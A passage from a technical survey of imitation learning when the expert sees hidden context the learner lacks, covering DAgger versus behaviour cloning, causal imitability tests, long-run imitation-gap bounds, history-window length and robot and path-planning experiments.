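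The simplest remedy is to set β to zero as soon as the learner can run without damage. One can still pretrain the network on the demonstrations, then remove them from the dataset. Setting β to zero this early gives up some of the benefit of mixing, but starting with short episodes or giving later rounds more weight would also limit the influence of poor early learners, without letting the expert act.

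Another remedy is to mark each action in the history with who took it. During use, every action carries the learner's mark. The network can then learn to treat the expert's actions as evidence about the context and its own as interventions. Similarly, Ortega and colleagues hold that an observed action and the same action as an intervention are best seen as two different symbols. They compare this to the brain sending its sensory system a copy of each motor command, which may be why people cannot tickle themselves. Marking actions makes the learning problem larger. Three binary symbols have 8 possible sequences, but 64 if each symbol can be either observed or an intervention.

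Marking works only if the decision about who acts does not depend on the hidden context. A coin toss meets this condition, and so does a rule that hands over control based only on the learner's history. A human safety driver who takes over after noticing ice does not, because long stretches without a takeover would then come mostly from dry roads, and the learner could treat the absence of a takeover as evidence that the road is dry. Once the safety driver leaves the car, there are no takeovers on icy roads either, so that inference no longer holds.

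### Path-planning experiments

Choudhury and colleagues tested cost-to-go training on two problems in which the hidden context is a map.

In one problem, a robot chooses where to take sensor readings to see as much as possible of the objects around it. The expert has the whole map, while the learner has only the record of where the robot has been and what it has measured. The learner's inputs include six standard heuristics for estimating how informative a location would be, and five of these heuristics, each used alone, served as baselines. The experiments covered seven types of environment, each with 100 training maps and 10 test maps. The robot could move anywhere without restriction in one version of the problem and had a travel budget in the other.

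With free movement among scattered blocks, the 95% interval for the learner's coverage was 37–41%, against 26–30% for the best heuristic. The learner's midpoint is 39% higher than the heuristic's, which matches the largest gain that Choudhury and colleagues report in their abstract. By midpoint, the learner was ahead in 10 of the 14 tests, level in one and slightly behind in three, but many of the intervals overlap, particularly in the tests with a travel budget.

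The free-movement learner trained only on the immediate gain from each reading, calculated from the true map. This makes the hallucinating oracle a greedy policy that picks the reading with the highest expected gain. If readings have diminishing returns in a suitable sense, this policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible expected coverage. The learner has the same guarantee, reduced by its training errors. No such guarantee holds with a travel budget, where the learner must also predict the value of whole routes.

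Choudhury and colleagues also compared DAgger-style training with Forward training on this problem. Forward training used 500 data points to train a separate policy for each of 30 time steps, or 15,000 in total. A single policy trained on aggregated data outperformed it by the fourth round, with 100 data points per round. The researchers suggest that the separate policies overfitted because nothing learned at one time step carried over to the others.

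In the other problem, the learner guides a search for a path through obstacles. At each step it picks a grid point to explore, and it discovers obstacles only where it has searched. The expert runs Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm backwards from the goal on the full map, which gives the cost-to-go from every point. One baseline used the same network and the same kind of labels, but was trained only on searches run by the expert. Another always explored the point closest to the goal in a straight line. The scores below measure search effort, rescaled so that 0 means 200 explored points and 1 means 5,000.

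| Type of map | Trained on a mix of its own and the expert's searches | Trained on the expert's searches only | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating gaps | 0.039 | 0.432 | 1.000 |
| Single trap | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Shifting gaps | 0.104 | 0.464 | 0.506 |
| Forest | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Trap and forest | 0.147 | 0.384 | 0.410 |
| Gaps and forest | 0.221 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
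| Mazes | 0.103 | 0.238 | 0.185 |
| Multiple traps | 0.479 | 0.480 | 0.648 |

Letting the learner run some of its own training searches never made it worse, and it helped a lot on maps with gaps. These results don't separate the effects of ordinary covariate shift from those of leakage, because expert-run searches cause both. Leakage was probably limited, since the network's inputs summarise the search so far and do not list the choices in order.

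The 70-fold speedup over A*, a standard search algorithm, appears to come from a single planning problem for a simulated helicopter in a canyon. A* explored 2,531 points in 7,000 milliseconds, while the learned search explored 18 in 100 milliseconds. But A* looks for the shortest path, and the learned search only had to find a path that works. Greedy search has the same aim as the learned search and took 500 milliseconds, so the fivefold speedup over greedy search is a fairer comparison. In a maze of no-fly zones for a small drone, the learned search took 120 milliseconds, greedy search took 400, and A* found no path within its one-second limit. The learned search also ran on board a real drone, replanning during flight.

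## Checking that the history can reveal the context

DAgger on histories trains the learner towards the right belief about the hidden context, but that belief may stay at fifty-fifty for the whole episode. If nothing the learner observes depends on the context, neither a longer history nor more expert labels will help. Before collecting labels, one should check whether the learner's history can reveal what the expert knows, and how much harm the learner's mistakes will do until then.

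### When no learner can match the expert

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) begins with drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings show where each car is and how fast it moves, but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. Let z be what the drone records and L the tail light ahead. A hidden fair coin decides whether L equals z. The right action is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. The driver sees both, so the driver is always right. The right action depends only on the coin, and z contains no information about the coin, so any policy based on z alone is right half the time.

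Their general test, the π-backdoor criterion, uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it influences. One deletes the arrows that leave the action, then checks whether some set of the learner's inputs blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. The traffic example fails the test because the tail light influences both the driver and the outcome. If the light influenced only the driver, as a hidden plan does, copying the driver's action frequencies would be enough.

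Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes if it uses a set of inputs that meets the criterion. They also prove that if no set meets it, no rule for choosing a policy from the recordings matches the expert in every environment that fits the diagram.

Extra inputs can make an otherwise successful clone fail. In one experiment, the recordings also showed whether a car on the left was braking, which depended on the tail light and on weather that affected the outcome. A clone without this input almost matched the expert, with a distance of 0.002 between their outcome distributions, but the distance was 0.29 when the input was included.

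*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that has no microphone. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine when a horn sounds, so a learner with cameras in all three directions can infer when it sounds and match the driver exactly. Without the side camera, the learner is right half the time whatever it does.

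They also extend the test to several actions in a row, where a later action can make up for an earlier one. Suppose the driver's first action depends on something hidden from the learner, and a sign that reveals it appears before the second action. If the first action affects the outcome only through the second, a learner that bases its second action on the sign alone will match the driver, even though it had to guess the first. But if the learner also uses its own first action as an input, that guess will influence its second action. If the sign appears only after the last action, no learner can be sure of matching the driver.

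These are worst-case results, so a failed test does not prove that a particular learner will do badly. Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random environments for each of several diagrams, including one that fails their test. For that diagram, clones missed the expert's average outcome by only about 0.2 percentage points. The gap may be much larger in a real task, because random environments tend to have weak links between variables.

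The frequencies in the recordings can also make imitation possible where the diagram alone does not. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the expert succeeds 82% of the time and picks action 0 in 82% of cases. A clone that copies those action frequencies succeeds only 70% of the time, but a learner that always picks action 0 matches the expert's 82% success rate. Finding this policy requires recordings of the outcome and of the variable through which the action affects it. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) also notes that imitation is possible in specific cases where the graphical criterion fails.

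### Matching the expert in the long run

In the traffic example, the learner makes only one decision. Suppose instead that the coin is tossed once per episode, and the learner makes hundreds of decisions and gets a noisy sign of whether each was right. It will make mistakes at first, but can eventually work out how the coin landed.

Swamy and colleagues ask whether the learner in such a problem matches the expert on average over a long episode, and measure this by the average imitation gap. In terms of total cost J, the gap is

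AIG(π, T) = [J(π) − J(π_E)] / T.

With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the gap cannot exceed 1. The learner matches the expert in the long run if the gap goes to zero as T grows.

The two policies are compared using test functions, which score each action after each history. The error at step t is the largest difference between the learner's average score and the expert's under any test function in a chosen class. The on-policy error ε_on(t) uses histories the learner produced, and the off-policy error ε_off(t) uses the expert's. Because the error compares only averages, a learner can have zero error even when the expert acts partly at random. In the five-armed bandit, the learner only has to pull the best arm as often as the expert does.

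A problem is asymptotically realizable if two conditions hold. The history must eventually contain enough information to predict the expert's cost-to-go for every action with the same rule in every context. The errors of some policy in Π must also go to zero as t grows. This is weaker than ordinary realizability because the policy may be wrong for any finite number of early steps.

The recoverability constant H is the largest difference in cost-to-go between any action and the expert's choice, in any state and context. (The previous section used H for entropy.) The constant plays the same role as u in the uTε bound, but it can be larger than u because it covers every cost-to-go function in the class, not only the true one.

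Theorem 5.4 gives a bound for each kind of training:

on-policy: lim AIG(π, T) ≤ H · ε_on(∞)

off-policy: lim AIG(π, T) ≤ Σₜ [ε_off(t) + δ_off(t)].

Here ε_on(∞) is the level that the on-policy error eventually stays at or below, and δ_off(t) is the error from replacing the context with the history in the test functions. The on-policy bound depends only on the errors that remain late in the episode, while the off-policy bound adds up every error from the first step onwards. The published proof drops a factor of 2 that the scaling of the test functions should add to both bounds, but this does not affect whether either bound is zero. A third bound covers methods that compare the learner's runs with the expert's recordings, and does not contain H.

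Theorem 5.7 treats training such a policy as a game in which one player picks the learner's policy and the other picks the test function that best exposes its errors. If the problem is asymptotically realizable and the policy is within ε of the best possible result in this game, the average gap tends to at most Hε. But the payoff is a limit over infinitely long episodes, so any real training run only approximates the game.

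### Why early errors fade in one bound and add up in the other

Both bounds come from the performance difference lemma, which splits the total cost difference into one term per step. One version is the decomposition behind the uTε bound:

J(π) − J(π_E) = Σₜ E[Q_E(hₜ, c, a) − Q_E(hₜ, c, a_E)], with hₜ from π.

Here a is the learner's action, a_E is the expert's, and the expert finishes the episode after either action. A mistake at step t therefore adds at most about H to the total gap. Dividing by T gives a gap per step of at most H times the average error per step. If the error goes to zero over time, its average does too, because the early steps become a negligible share of the episode.

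The lemma also works in the other direction:

J(π) − J(π_E) = Σₜ E[Q_π(hₜ, c, a) − Q_π(hₜ, c, a_E)], with hₜ from π_E.

This version applies to cloning because the histories come from the expert. However, Q_π is the cost when the learner finishes the episode. The learner may never recover from a mistake, so a single term can be as large as T. Dividing by T cancels that factor and leaves the plain sum of the errors.

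If a learner has an 80% chance of making a mistake on each of its first 20 steps and makes none afterwards, it makes 16 mistakes on average, whatever the horizon. If H = 1, its average gap is at most 16/T, which is 0.16 for 100 steps and 0.016 for 1,000. On the icy road, one missed decision can add 14 to the total gap, so the bound becomes 224/T. This is 0.22 for 1,000 steps but 2.24 for 100, which guarantees nothing because the average gap cannot exceed 1. A clone with the same error rates on the expert's histories has a bound of 16 for every horizon, which also guarantees nothing.

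### The cliff example

An upper bound of 16 does not prove that a clone does badly. Theorem 5.5 states that for some problems the off-policy gap really is about as large as the sum of the errors. The proof uses a walk along a cliff edge. One wrong action sends the learner to the bottom, where it stays and loses the full reward at every remaining step. The expert never falls. At step t, a learner still on the edge takes the wrong action with probability 1/(t + 1), so its error on the expert's states goes to zero. The published calculation gives an average gap of

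(1/T) Σₜ (T − t)/(t + 1).

This formula omits the probability that the learner is still standing at step t, so it counts a 1/(t + 1) chance of falling even for a learner that has already fallen. For 100 steps it gives an average loss of 3.24 per step, which is impossible because the loss at each step is at most 1.

The chance of surviving the first t − 1 steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (t − 1)/t = 1/t. The learner therefore falls at step t with probability 1/(t(t + 1)), and the correct average gap is

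(1/T) Σₜ (T − t)/(t(t + 1)).

| Steps T | Published formula | With survival included | Same error rate, but each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.49 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

The corrected gap tends to 1. The example still supports the warning about cloning, because the learner ends up doing as badly as possible even though its error vanishes. But the example does not show that the gap is about as large as the sum of the errors, because that sum is infinite here. A learner that falls with probability 10% at the first step and never afterwards shows this better, since the sum of its errors and its long-run gap are both 0.1. If the chance of falling at step t is instead 1/(t + 1)², the errors add up to 0.64 and the gap tends to 0.5.

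The cliff has no hidden context, so it shows only the consequences of early mistakes. It also does not show a difference between cloning and DAgger. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), an earlier paper by the same group, points out that the cliff is not recoverable for any H below T. The on-policy bound therefore gives no useful guarantee there, and expert labels from the bottom of the cliff would not help the learner climb back.

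*Of Moments and Matching* also describes the LOOP problem, which illustrates the difference better. In LOOP, a wrong action leads to a state that is not in the recordings but from which the expert would return immediately. A clone may keep making mistakes in that state until the episode ends, while a learner with expert labels for that state can return. The last column of the table shows the gap for a learner that makes mistakes at the same rate as on the cliff but loses only one step per mistake.

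### What a long-run guarantee leaves out

The theorem applies in the limit of very long episodes, but many tasks are short. An approach to the stop line takes about 100 decisions, so a learner that needs 20 of them to identify the context acts under uncertainty for a fifth of the episode. The average gap can also go to zero as episodes get longer while the total harm from early mistakes stays the same. This matters if one of those mistakes injures someone, because driving safely afterwards does not undo the injury.

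The guarantee also requires H to stay bounded as episodes get longer, which rules out irreversible early mistakes like those on the cliff.

The history must also reveal the context under whatever policy the learner ends up with. The icy road example fails this requirement because a car that never brakes gets no evidence about the ice. Even the bandit proof assumes that the learner sometimes pulls an arm it did not intend to, so it keeps getting evidence about every arm.

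If the context changes during the episode, the learner may have to identify it again each time. If it makes 16 mistakes identifying each new context and the context changes every 200 steps, it is wrong on 8% of steps for as long as it runs. Swamy and colleagues say that their results extend to any problem where the learner can eventually match the expert, but a problem whose context keeps changing like this does not meet that condition.

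One experiment tested part of the theory with a simulated four-legged robot that had to run at a target speed. The learner could not see the target for the first 200 steps. When the target appeared in the input, errors on the learners' own runs fell, and they fell most for DAgger. Adding history still made the learners trained by behavioral cloning perform worse. The experiment tests whether a learner can recover after acting without the target. It is a weak test of whether the learner can infer the context from experience, because the target eventually appears whatever the robot does.

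### Estimating the achievable match before training

The best possible rate of agreement with the expert's actions can be estimated before any policy is trained. For a learner that sees only h, it is

E[maxₐ P(a_E = a | h)],

which is one minus the error floor under the 0–1 loss. Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, call this recoverability, in a different sense from u and H. Their main example is ordering medical tests under a budget. The expert is a program that knows the diagnosis and the results of tests nobody has ordered yet, and it picks the test that would improve a prediction most. The learner sees only the results so far.

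Their estimator needs a set of cases labelled with the expert's choice. For each case, it finds the k most similar cases, based on what the learner can see, and calculates the share of them that have the most common expert action. It then averages these shares over all cases. Before the learner had acquired any information, the estimates ranged from 0.30 to 0.51 across six datasets, compared with 0.08 to 0.17 for choosing at random.

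These estimates may be too high, because the most common action in a small group looks more common than it really is. With ten neighbours and eleven equally likely actions that are unrelated to the input, the estimator would average about 0.26, although no learner could do better than 0.09. The lowest published estimate, 0.30, comes from a dataset with eleven actions. Meng and colleagues use ten neighbours in a related check, and if they used the same number here, that estimate is barely above the 0.26 expected by chance. It is safer to predict each case's expert action from its neighbours alone and count how often the prediction is right. This gives a conservative estimate, since the best possible learner must do at least as well on average.

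Meng and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining gap between learner and expert comes from missing information. Changing the network design moved accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. A learner trained on the test cases themselves closed 16% to 54% of the gap, but this result is harder to interpret because such a learner can memorise individual cases.

A learner can perform well despite a low rate of agreement with the expert. On brain tumour data, the estimated ceiling on agreement was about 0.51, yet the learner obtained 90% of the possible gain in diagnostic accuracy at under a quarter of the full cost. Several tests may be nearly as good as the expert's first choice. It therefore makes sense to estimate how much disagreements reduce performance as well as how often they occur.

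The same estimate can be made for histories in a simulator:

1. Run a range of rough policies that cannot see the context.
2. Ask the expert for its action at each step.
3. Predict those actions from the histories, and test the predictions on episodes kept out of training.
4. Plot the agreement separately for each time step.

If the curve rises to the level that the expert's randomness allows, the history reveals what the expert knows. A flat curve suggests that the learner needs a better sensor, or that the rough policies never took the actions that would expose the context.

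The histories must not come from the expert, because its first decision on the icy road reveals the ice. If a policy that can't observe the frost keeps going at 50 metres, agreement stays at 50% until it brakes. Meng and colleagues avoid the problem with expert histories by randomly choosing which test results the learner already has.

*Racing the Clock* (2026) describes a similar case in which a robot searches for objects. From the same starting view, an expert that knows where the objects are may turn left in one scene and right in another. An average over all time steps could hide this early disagreement, so it is better to make a separate estimate for each time step.

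Information theory gives another way to calculate the limit. In an idealised case in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), the expert has R equally likely ways of behaving, each with its own action, and the present observation gives no clue which one applies. If the learner's memory holds I bits about this, its error rate D must satisfy

I ≥ log₂ R − h₂(D) − D · log₂(R − 1),

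where h₂(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D), for error rates up to 1 − 1/R. With two behaviours, such as braking on ice and carrying on when dry, half a bit of information leaves an error rate of at least 11%. Getting it down to 1% takes 0.92 bits. With five behaviours, a 10% error rate takes 1.65 bits out of a possible 2.32.

### Identifying a target from recordings

Without a simulator or an expert to question, one has to rely on assumptions about what caused the recorded actions. Recent causal work makes these assumptions explicit, but those assumptions often exclude the kind of context considered here.

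*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* adapts Kumor and colleagues' test to episodes of a thousand steps or more, where checking the whole diagram is impractical. The adapted test checks a short window and applies the result throughout the episode. The proof assumes that hidden influences reach back only a limited number of steps. A context that lasts for the whole episode violates this assumption because it links every step to every other, so this test could not certify a learner for the icy road.

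In one experiment, a four-legged robot moves through a maze with a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. While the wind followed its training pattern, learners that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it. When the pattern changed, every learner that used the compass failed, while the best causal method succeeded in 91% of runs in the medium-sized maze, compared with 88% for the expert. An evaluation under training conditions would have missed the problem. The change in wind pattern is a change in the distribution of contexts, which is a separate risk from the learner's own drift.

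*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* separates hidden variables that the expert sees from noise that the expert cannot see but that affects the recorded actions. If this noise is correlated across all time steps, the learner cannot distinguish it from the expert's intentions using the recordings. The method therefore has to assume a limit on the correlation. Without that limit, one can at best calculate a range for the effect of the state on the expert's actions.

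Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, allow the hidden state to change over time and use noisy measurements of it. They give conditions under which recordings alone identify the action the expert would choose most often in a given visible state, averaged over the hidden states in the population. A change in sensor noise does not alter this action, but it can cause errors in a clone that uses the measurements directly.

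But a target we can identify from recordings is not always good to follow. If 30% of mornings are icy, a learner that follows this target will never brake at 50 metres, like a learner trained with the 0–1 loss. It also won't adapt after the car slips, because the target depends only on the current visible state.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives conditions under which cloning can match the expert, and then conditions for learning policies that do at least as well. Learning such policies requires some knowledge of the form of the reward, much as training on cost-to-go requires known costs.

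## Choosing the history length and the expert

A short history window may leave out the moment that revealed the context, so the learner can't use that evidence. A longer window takes more compute to train on and makes unfamiliar inputs more likely. The choice of expert also matters, because two experts that do a task equally well can differ a lot in how easy they are to imitate.

### Running at a hidden speed

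Swamy and colleagues tested learners on two running robots, with and without a history of the last five states and the last four actions. History lowered the clones' reward without sharply lowering that of the DAgger learners. On HalfCheetah, where the learner saw only whether it was above or below its target speed, history also helped the DAgger learners match the expert's actions more closely in the states they themselves reached late in the 1,000-step episodes.

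A learner that sees only the last five steps cannot accumulate evidence over 1,000 steps, so the late gain in accuracy probably comes from something else. Once the robot has settled near the target speed, its current speed is a good estimate of the target. The robot can also reach the target without estimating it, by speeding up when below it and slowing down when above it. This makes HalfCheetah a limited test of whether a learner can infer a context from its history.

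The tests were also small, with two tasks, one window length and four runs of each method. Cloning and DAgger used almost the same amount of computation (100,000 and 95,000 training updates on HalfCheetah), but DAgger ended with about eight times as many expert labels. The clones learned from 25 expert episodes, while DAgger started from the same 25 and added nine rounds of 20 episodes. This difference fits Vuorio and colleagues' suggestion that the clones had too little data.

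### Equal numbers of labels

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of labels. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, did this with a robot arm that pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target. The arm blocks the camera while it works, so the learner sees only the objects that remain in view. The expert, a policy trained in a simulator, sees all eleven. The learner also receives its own previous action and a plan that the expert made from the starting scene, and it uses a recurrent memory instead of a fixed window.

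The table gives success rates on 511 test scenes, averaged over three training runs. Every learner had 10,000 training updates.

| Expert labels | Who controlled the robot when the states arose | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | Expert | 66.7% |
| 26,373 | Learner | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | Expert | 78.8% |
| 111,555 | Expert at first, then the learner for three rounds of DAgger | 90.7% |

Labeling the learner's own states instead of the expert's, with the number of labels unchanged, raised success by 21 points, while quadrupling the labels on the expert's states raised it by only 12. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round, which raised success from 66.7% to 87.1%. The label count understates the work needed to collect learner-visited states, though, because someone has to train a learner first.

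Removing memory from the DAgger-trained learner lowered its success by 4.9 points. Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not test a clone without memory, so their results do not show whether latching lowered the clone's success. Ordinary covariate shift could explain the gap, because one unusual push changes where all the objects lie afterwards. On a real arm, the DAgger learner succeeded in 36 of 40 trials and the expert in 38. The expert took almost three times as long, because it had to keep pulling the arm back to see the whole scene.

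Training on learner-visited histories does not always give better results. *WAM-OPD* (2026) compares further training of a robot model on its own runs with further training on its teacher's, using 36 runs per task in both cases. Training on the model's own runs gave a much higher success rate on one task (65% against 27%), a lower one on another (60% against 75%) and the same on a third (100%). With 60 trials per task, the 15-point deficit on the second task could be partly chance. Relying on teacher histories also does less harm when the model rarely strays far from them, and this model could already do all three tasks some of the time.

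### Walkers, dogs and humanoids

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study when imitating a fully informed expert beats plain reinforcement learning. They test a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid. The expert sees the body's exact state. The imitation learner sees the last three camera images and trains with squared error, using either behavior cloning or DAgger. The reinforcement learner gets the same three images and the task's reward, but no expert.

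The simulated bodies move deterministically, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. Under these conditions DAgger reached the highest reward on all three tasks and got there faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the expert. Cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid.

Mu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, found more mixed results on 16 simulated tasks. DAgger did much better than reinforcement learning on hard tasks, and about the same or slightly worse on easy ones. It usually took less time and performed more consistently. The reinforcement learning baseline was stronger in these tests because its value estimator received the full state during training.

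Song and colleagues also varied the episode length from 50 to 450 steps, and rescaled rewards so that the total for an episode was at most 1. The clone's shortfall grew strongly with length, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found almost no growth in similar tasks, but their clones could represent the expert. This suggests that long episodes hurt a clone mainly when its input lacks something the expert uses, as Rohatgi and colleagues' theory predicts.

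Latching may matter less here than in the running-robot tests, because Song and colleagues stack images without past actions. A clone with this input cannot read its last action directly, although it can infer much of it from how the body moved between images. Song and colleagues say it is unclear whether latching explains the gap between cloning and DAgger. Leaving out actions is also a disadvantage in tasks like the icy road, where the learner needs its past brake requests to interpret a change in speed.

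The information missing from the images also differs from a fixed context. When Song and colleagues trained a network to predict the humanoid's state from images, it estimated joint angles well but joint speeds badly. The squared error was 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow and 0.82 for the turning speed of the left ankle, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. Joint speeds change from moment to moment, so only the most recent images carry much information about them.

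### Uncertainty and forgetting

Two different errors limit a learner with a window, and Song and colleagues separate them. Write b(s | hₜ) for the belief about the hidden state s given the full history. The decodability error at step t is

E[1 − max_s b(s | hₜ)],

the chance of being wrong when one guesses the most probable state. It measures the uncertainty that remains even if the learner forgets nothing. The belief contraction error measures what the learner loses by forgetting:

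E[Σ_s |b(s | hₜ) − b_L(s | last L steps)|].

Here b_L is the belief of an observer who knew nothing L steps ago and has used only what happened since. This error ranges from 0, when the older history adds nothing, to 2.

Suppose the car taps its brake once, measures how much it slows, and then coasts. The full history now shows whether there is ice, so the decodability error is zero. Coasting gives no further evidence, so once the tap falls outside a half-second window, an observer who sees only that window is back to a fifty-fifty guess about the ice, and the contraction error is 1. A window long enough to include the tap would fix this.

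Now suppose a hidden coin is tossed again at every step and a sensor misreads it 1% of the time. Earlier readings carry no information about the current toss, so the contraction error is zero for any window. The decodability error stays at 1% however long the history is.

### What a longer window guarantees

Song and colleagues turn these two errors into a bound for an idealised problem. At each step the observation identifies the hidden state with probability at least 1 − δ, and is otherwise arbitrary. There are S possible states, the dynamics are deterministic, and an episode earns at most 1 in total. A learner with an L-step window, trained by a version of Forward training on unlimited data, then falls short of the expert by at most

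O(δ) + 2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2).

(H is the number of steps in an episode here, not the recoverability constant.)

The first term comes from summing the decodability errors over the episode, and the second from summing the contraction errors. The first term does not grow with H because deterministic dynamics preserve what the learner has found out. If a hidden yes-or-no fact stays fixed and each reading is wrong 1% of the time, the best guess is wrong 1% of the time after one or two readings, 0.03% after three and 0.001% after five. These error rates add up to an average of about 0.02 wrong guesses per episode, however long it lasts.

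Each step added to the window multiplies the second term by √(8δ), which is about 0.28 when δ = 0.01. With S = 10 and H = 100, the term starts at 2 × 100 × √10 ≈ 632. The last column of the table gives the number of different windows possible with ten observations and four actions.

| Window L | Second term of the bound | Possible windows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 14 | 64,000 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.6 million |
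| 6 | 0.32 | 4.1 billion |
| 8 | 0.026 | 6.6 trillion |

A shortfall can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for a window of four steps. With eight steps, forgetting reduces the reward by at most 2.6%. Noisier observations need longer windows. Bringing the second term below 0.1 takes 7 steps at δ = 0.01 and 20 steps at δ = 0.05. At δ = 1/8 or more, a longer window does not shrink the term.

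These figures are more useful for comparing windows than for guaranteeing a learner's performance. In the published proof, the constant inside O(δ) is so large that the first term exceeds 1 at δ = 0.01, although the example with the fixed fact suggests that the true loss is far smaller. The idealised problem also doesn't cover the icy road. If ice and dry road look the same to the camera, δ is at least one half, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

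For a method that learns a separate answer for every window, the number of samples and the running time grow exponentially in L, roughly like the last column. Reinforcement learning with windows has a similar guarantee, and its requirements also grow exponentially. A neural network can treat similar windows alike, so it does not need to train on every window, but it still needs enough of them to learn which differences matter.

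### When the dynamics are noisy

The first term stays small only because nothing disturbs the hidden state between readings. In the fresh-coin example, the learner's best guess is wrong once per 100 steps on average, instead of 0.02 times per episode. Song and colleagues use such a coin to prove that, with noisy dynamics, any learner's behaviour over a whole episode can differ from the expert's by an amount proportional to δH, however long its window is. With δ = 0.01 and H = 100, a learner that follows the sensor acts differently from the expert at least once in 63% of episodes.

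This result concerns how closely the learner's behavior matches the expert's, and the loss of reward can be much smaller than the mismatch. In this construction each wrong guess loses only 1/H of the reward, so the learner that follows the sensor still gets 99% of it, the most that any policy without access to the coin could get. Departures from the expert's behavior reduce the reward much more when a single wrong step can ruin an episode, as when a humanoid falls.

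Song and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to every motor command of the humanoid and the dog. They gave DAgger and reinforcement learning windows of two, three or four images. The longer windows did not help DAgger. They sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though training took longer. Reinforcement learning outperformed DAgger at the higher noise levels.

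Whatever the history length, a reinforcement learner has one advantage over an imitator because it trains on the reward it can earn with its own limited information. It can therefore discover a cautious gait that works when it is unsure how fast its limbs are moving. The expert never demonstrates this gait because it never needs it, just as the driver who can see past the lorry never demonstrates an emergency stop.

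It is less clear whether the theory explains these results. Song and colleagues estimated belief contraction by comparing networks that predict the state from two to five images with one that uses ten. The difference shrank only slightly as the number of images rose from two to five, and motor noise barely changed it. The dog had the largest estimated error of the three bodies, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best possible result on it. The estimate used the expert's runs, so it may be a poor guide to what a learner forgets in its own runs.

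### Picking a window

The right length depends mostly on how long the learner has to remember something it can no longer see. *ACiT* (2026) reports results for several history lengths on robot arms, where the policy's input includes a history of the arm's joint positions. One frame gave the worst results, four closed most of the gap to the best result, eight were best or tied for best, and sixteen were slightly worse than eight. Joint positions a few frames apart show how fast the arm is moving, and older ones add little.

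Other tasks need a much longer history. In *WorldToken* (2026), a robot sorts blocks through a series of swaps. Lengthening the history used at test time from 32 to 608 steps raised success from 28% to 95%. Every episode that required only one swap succeeded at all the lengths tested, so a test set made up of those episodes would have made 32 steps look sufficient.

A longer window also harms a clone in another way, which *BPP* attributes to poor coverage: the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and expert recordings contain very few of them. In one of its tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit password and must remember how many buttons it has pressed. The researchers trained the network to predict that number as well as the action, which should have taught it exactly what to remember. It became more accurate on the expert's histories, but on its own histories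 its counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%.

Predicting longer sequences of actions helped more. When the robot moved from the expert's histories to its own, its error in estimating the number of presses grew 7.2-fold if it had learned to predict 10 actions at a time, and 2.9-fold if it had learned 50. Part of the benefit remained when the robot predicted 50 actions but carried out only 10 before predicting again. Other remedies shorten the input, for example by keeping only a few key frames. DAgger addresses the coverage problem more directly by adding the learner's own histories to the data.

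However, a window can make DAgger's data inconsistent between rounds. With full histories, the expert's labels for the same input are consistent across rounds, because the input contains everything the learner based its actions on. A window may omit some of that information. Suppose a good learner taps the brake early in the drive and carries on only if the road is dry. Once the tap has left the window, the coasting that follows is still evidence of a dry road. A learner from an early round that never tests the brake coasts on any road, so its coasting doesn't indicate whether the road is dry. The expert's labels for the same window then differ between rounds, and the old data can mislead the new learner.

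Song and colleagues avoid this in their proof by having the learner act at random for L steps before each label, which is impractical in a real car. Giving later rounds more weight is more practical. Discarding old data altogether is probably a mistake, since Mu and colleagues found that DAgger did much better when it kept earlier runs than when it trained only on the latest ones.

I would choose the history length based on how much time can pass between the evidence and the decision that needs it. If the gap is a few steps, as with joint speeds, a handful of frames should be enough. If it is most of an episode, a recurrent memory or a summary of past events is likely to work better than a very long window. I would then train learners with DAgger at several lengths and compare them on their own runs, broken down by time step. If the learner's mismatch with the expert on those runs stops falling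 while the task still goes badly, a longer window won't help, and I would change the expert next.

### Experts that are easier to imitate

Uncertainty about the hidden state does no harm if the expert would take the same action in every state the learner considers possible. Song and colleagues therefore replace the decodability error in their bound with an action-prediction error, the probability that the expert's action differs from the most probable one given the history. This is the error floor under the 0–1 loss. For a deterministic expert, it is never larger than the decodability error and can be much smaller. Unlike the decodability error, it depends on the expert, so choosing a different expert can lower it.

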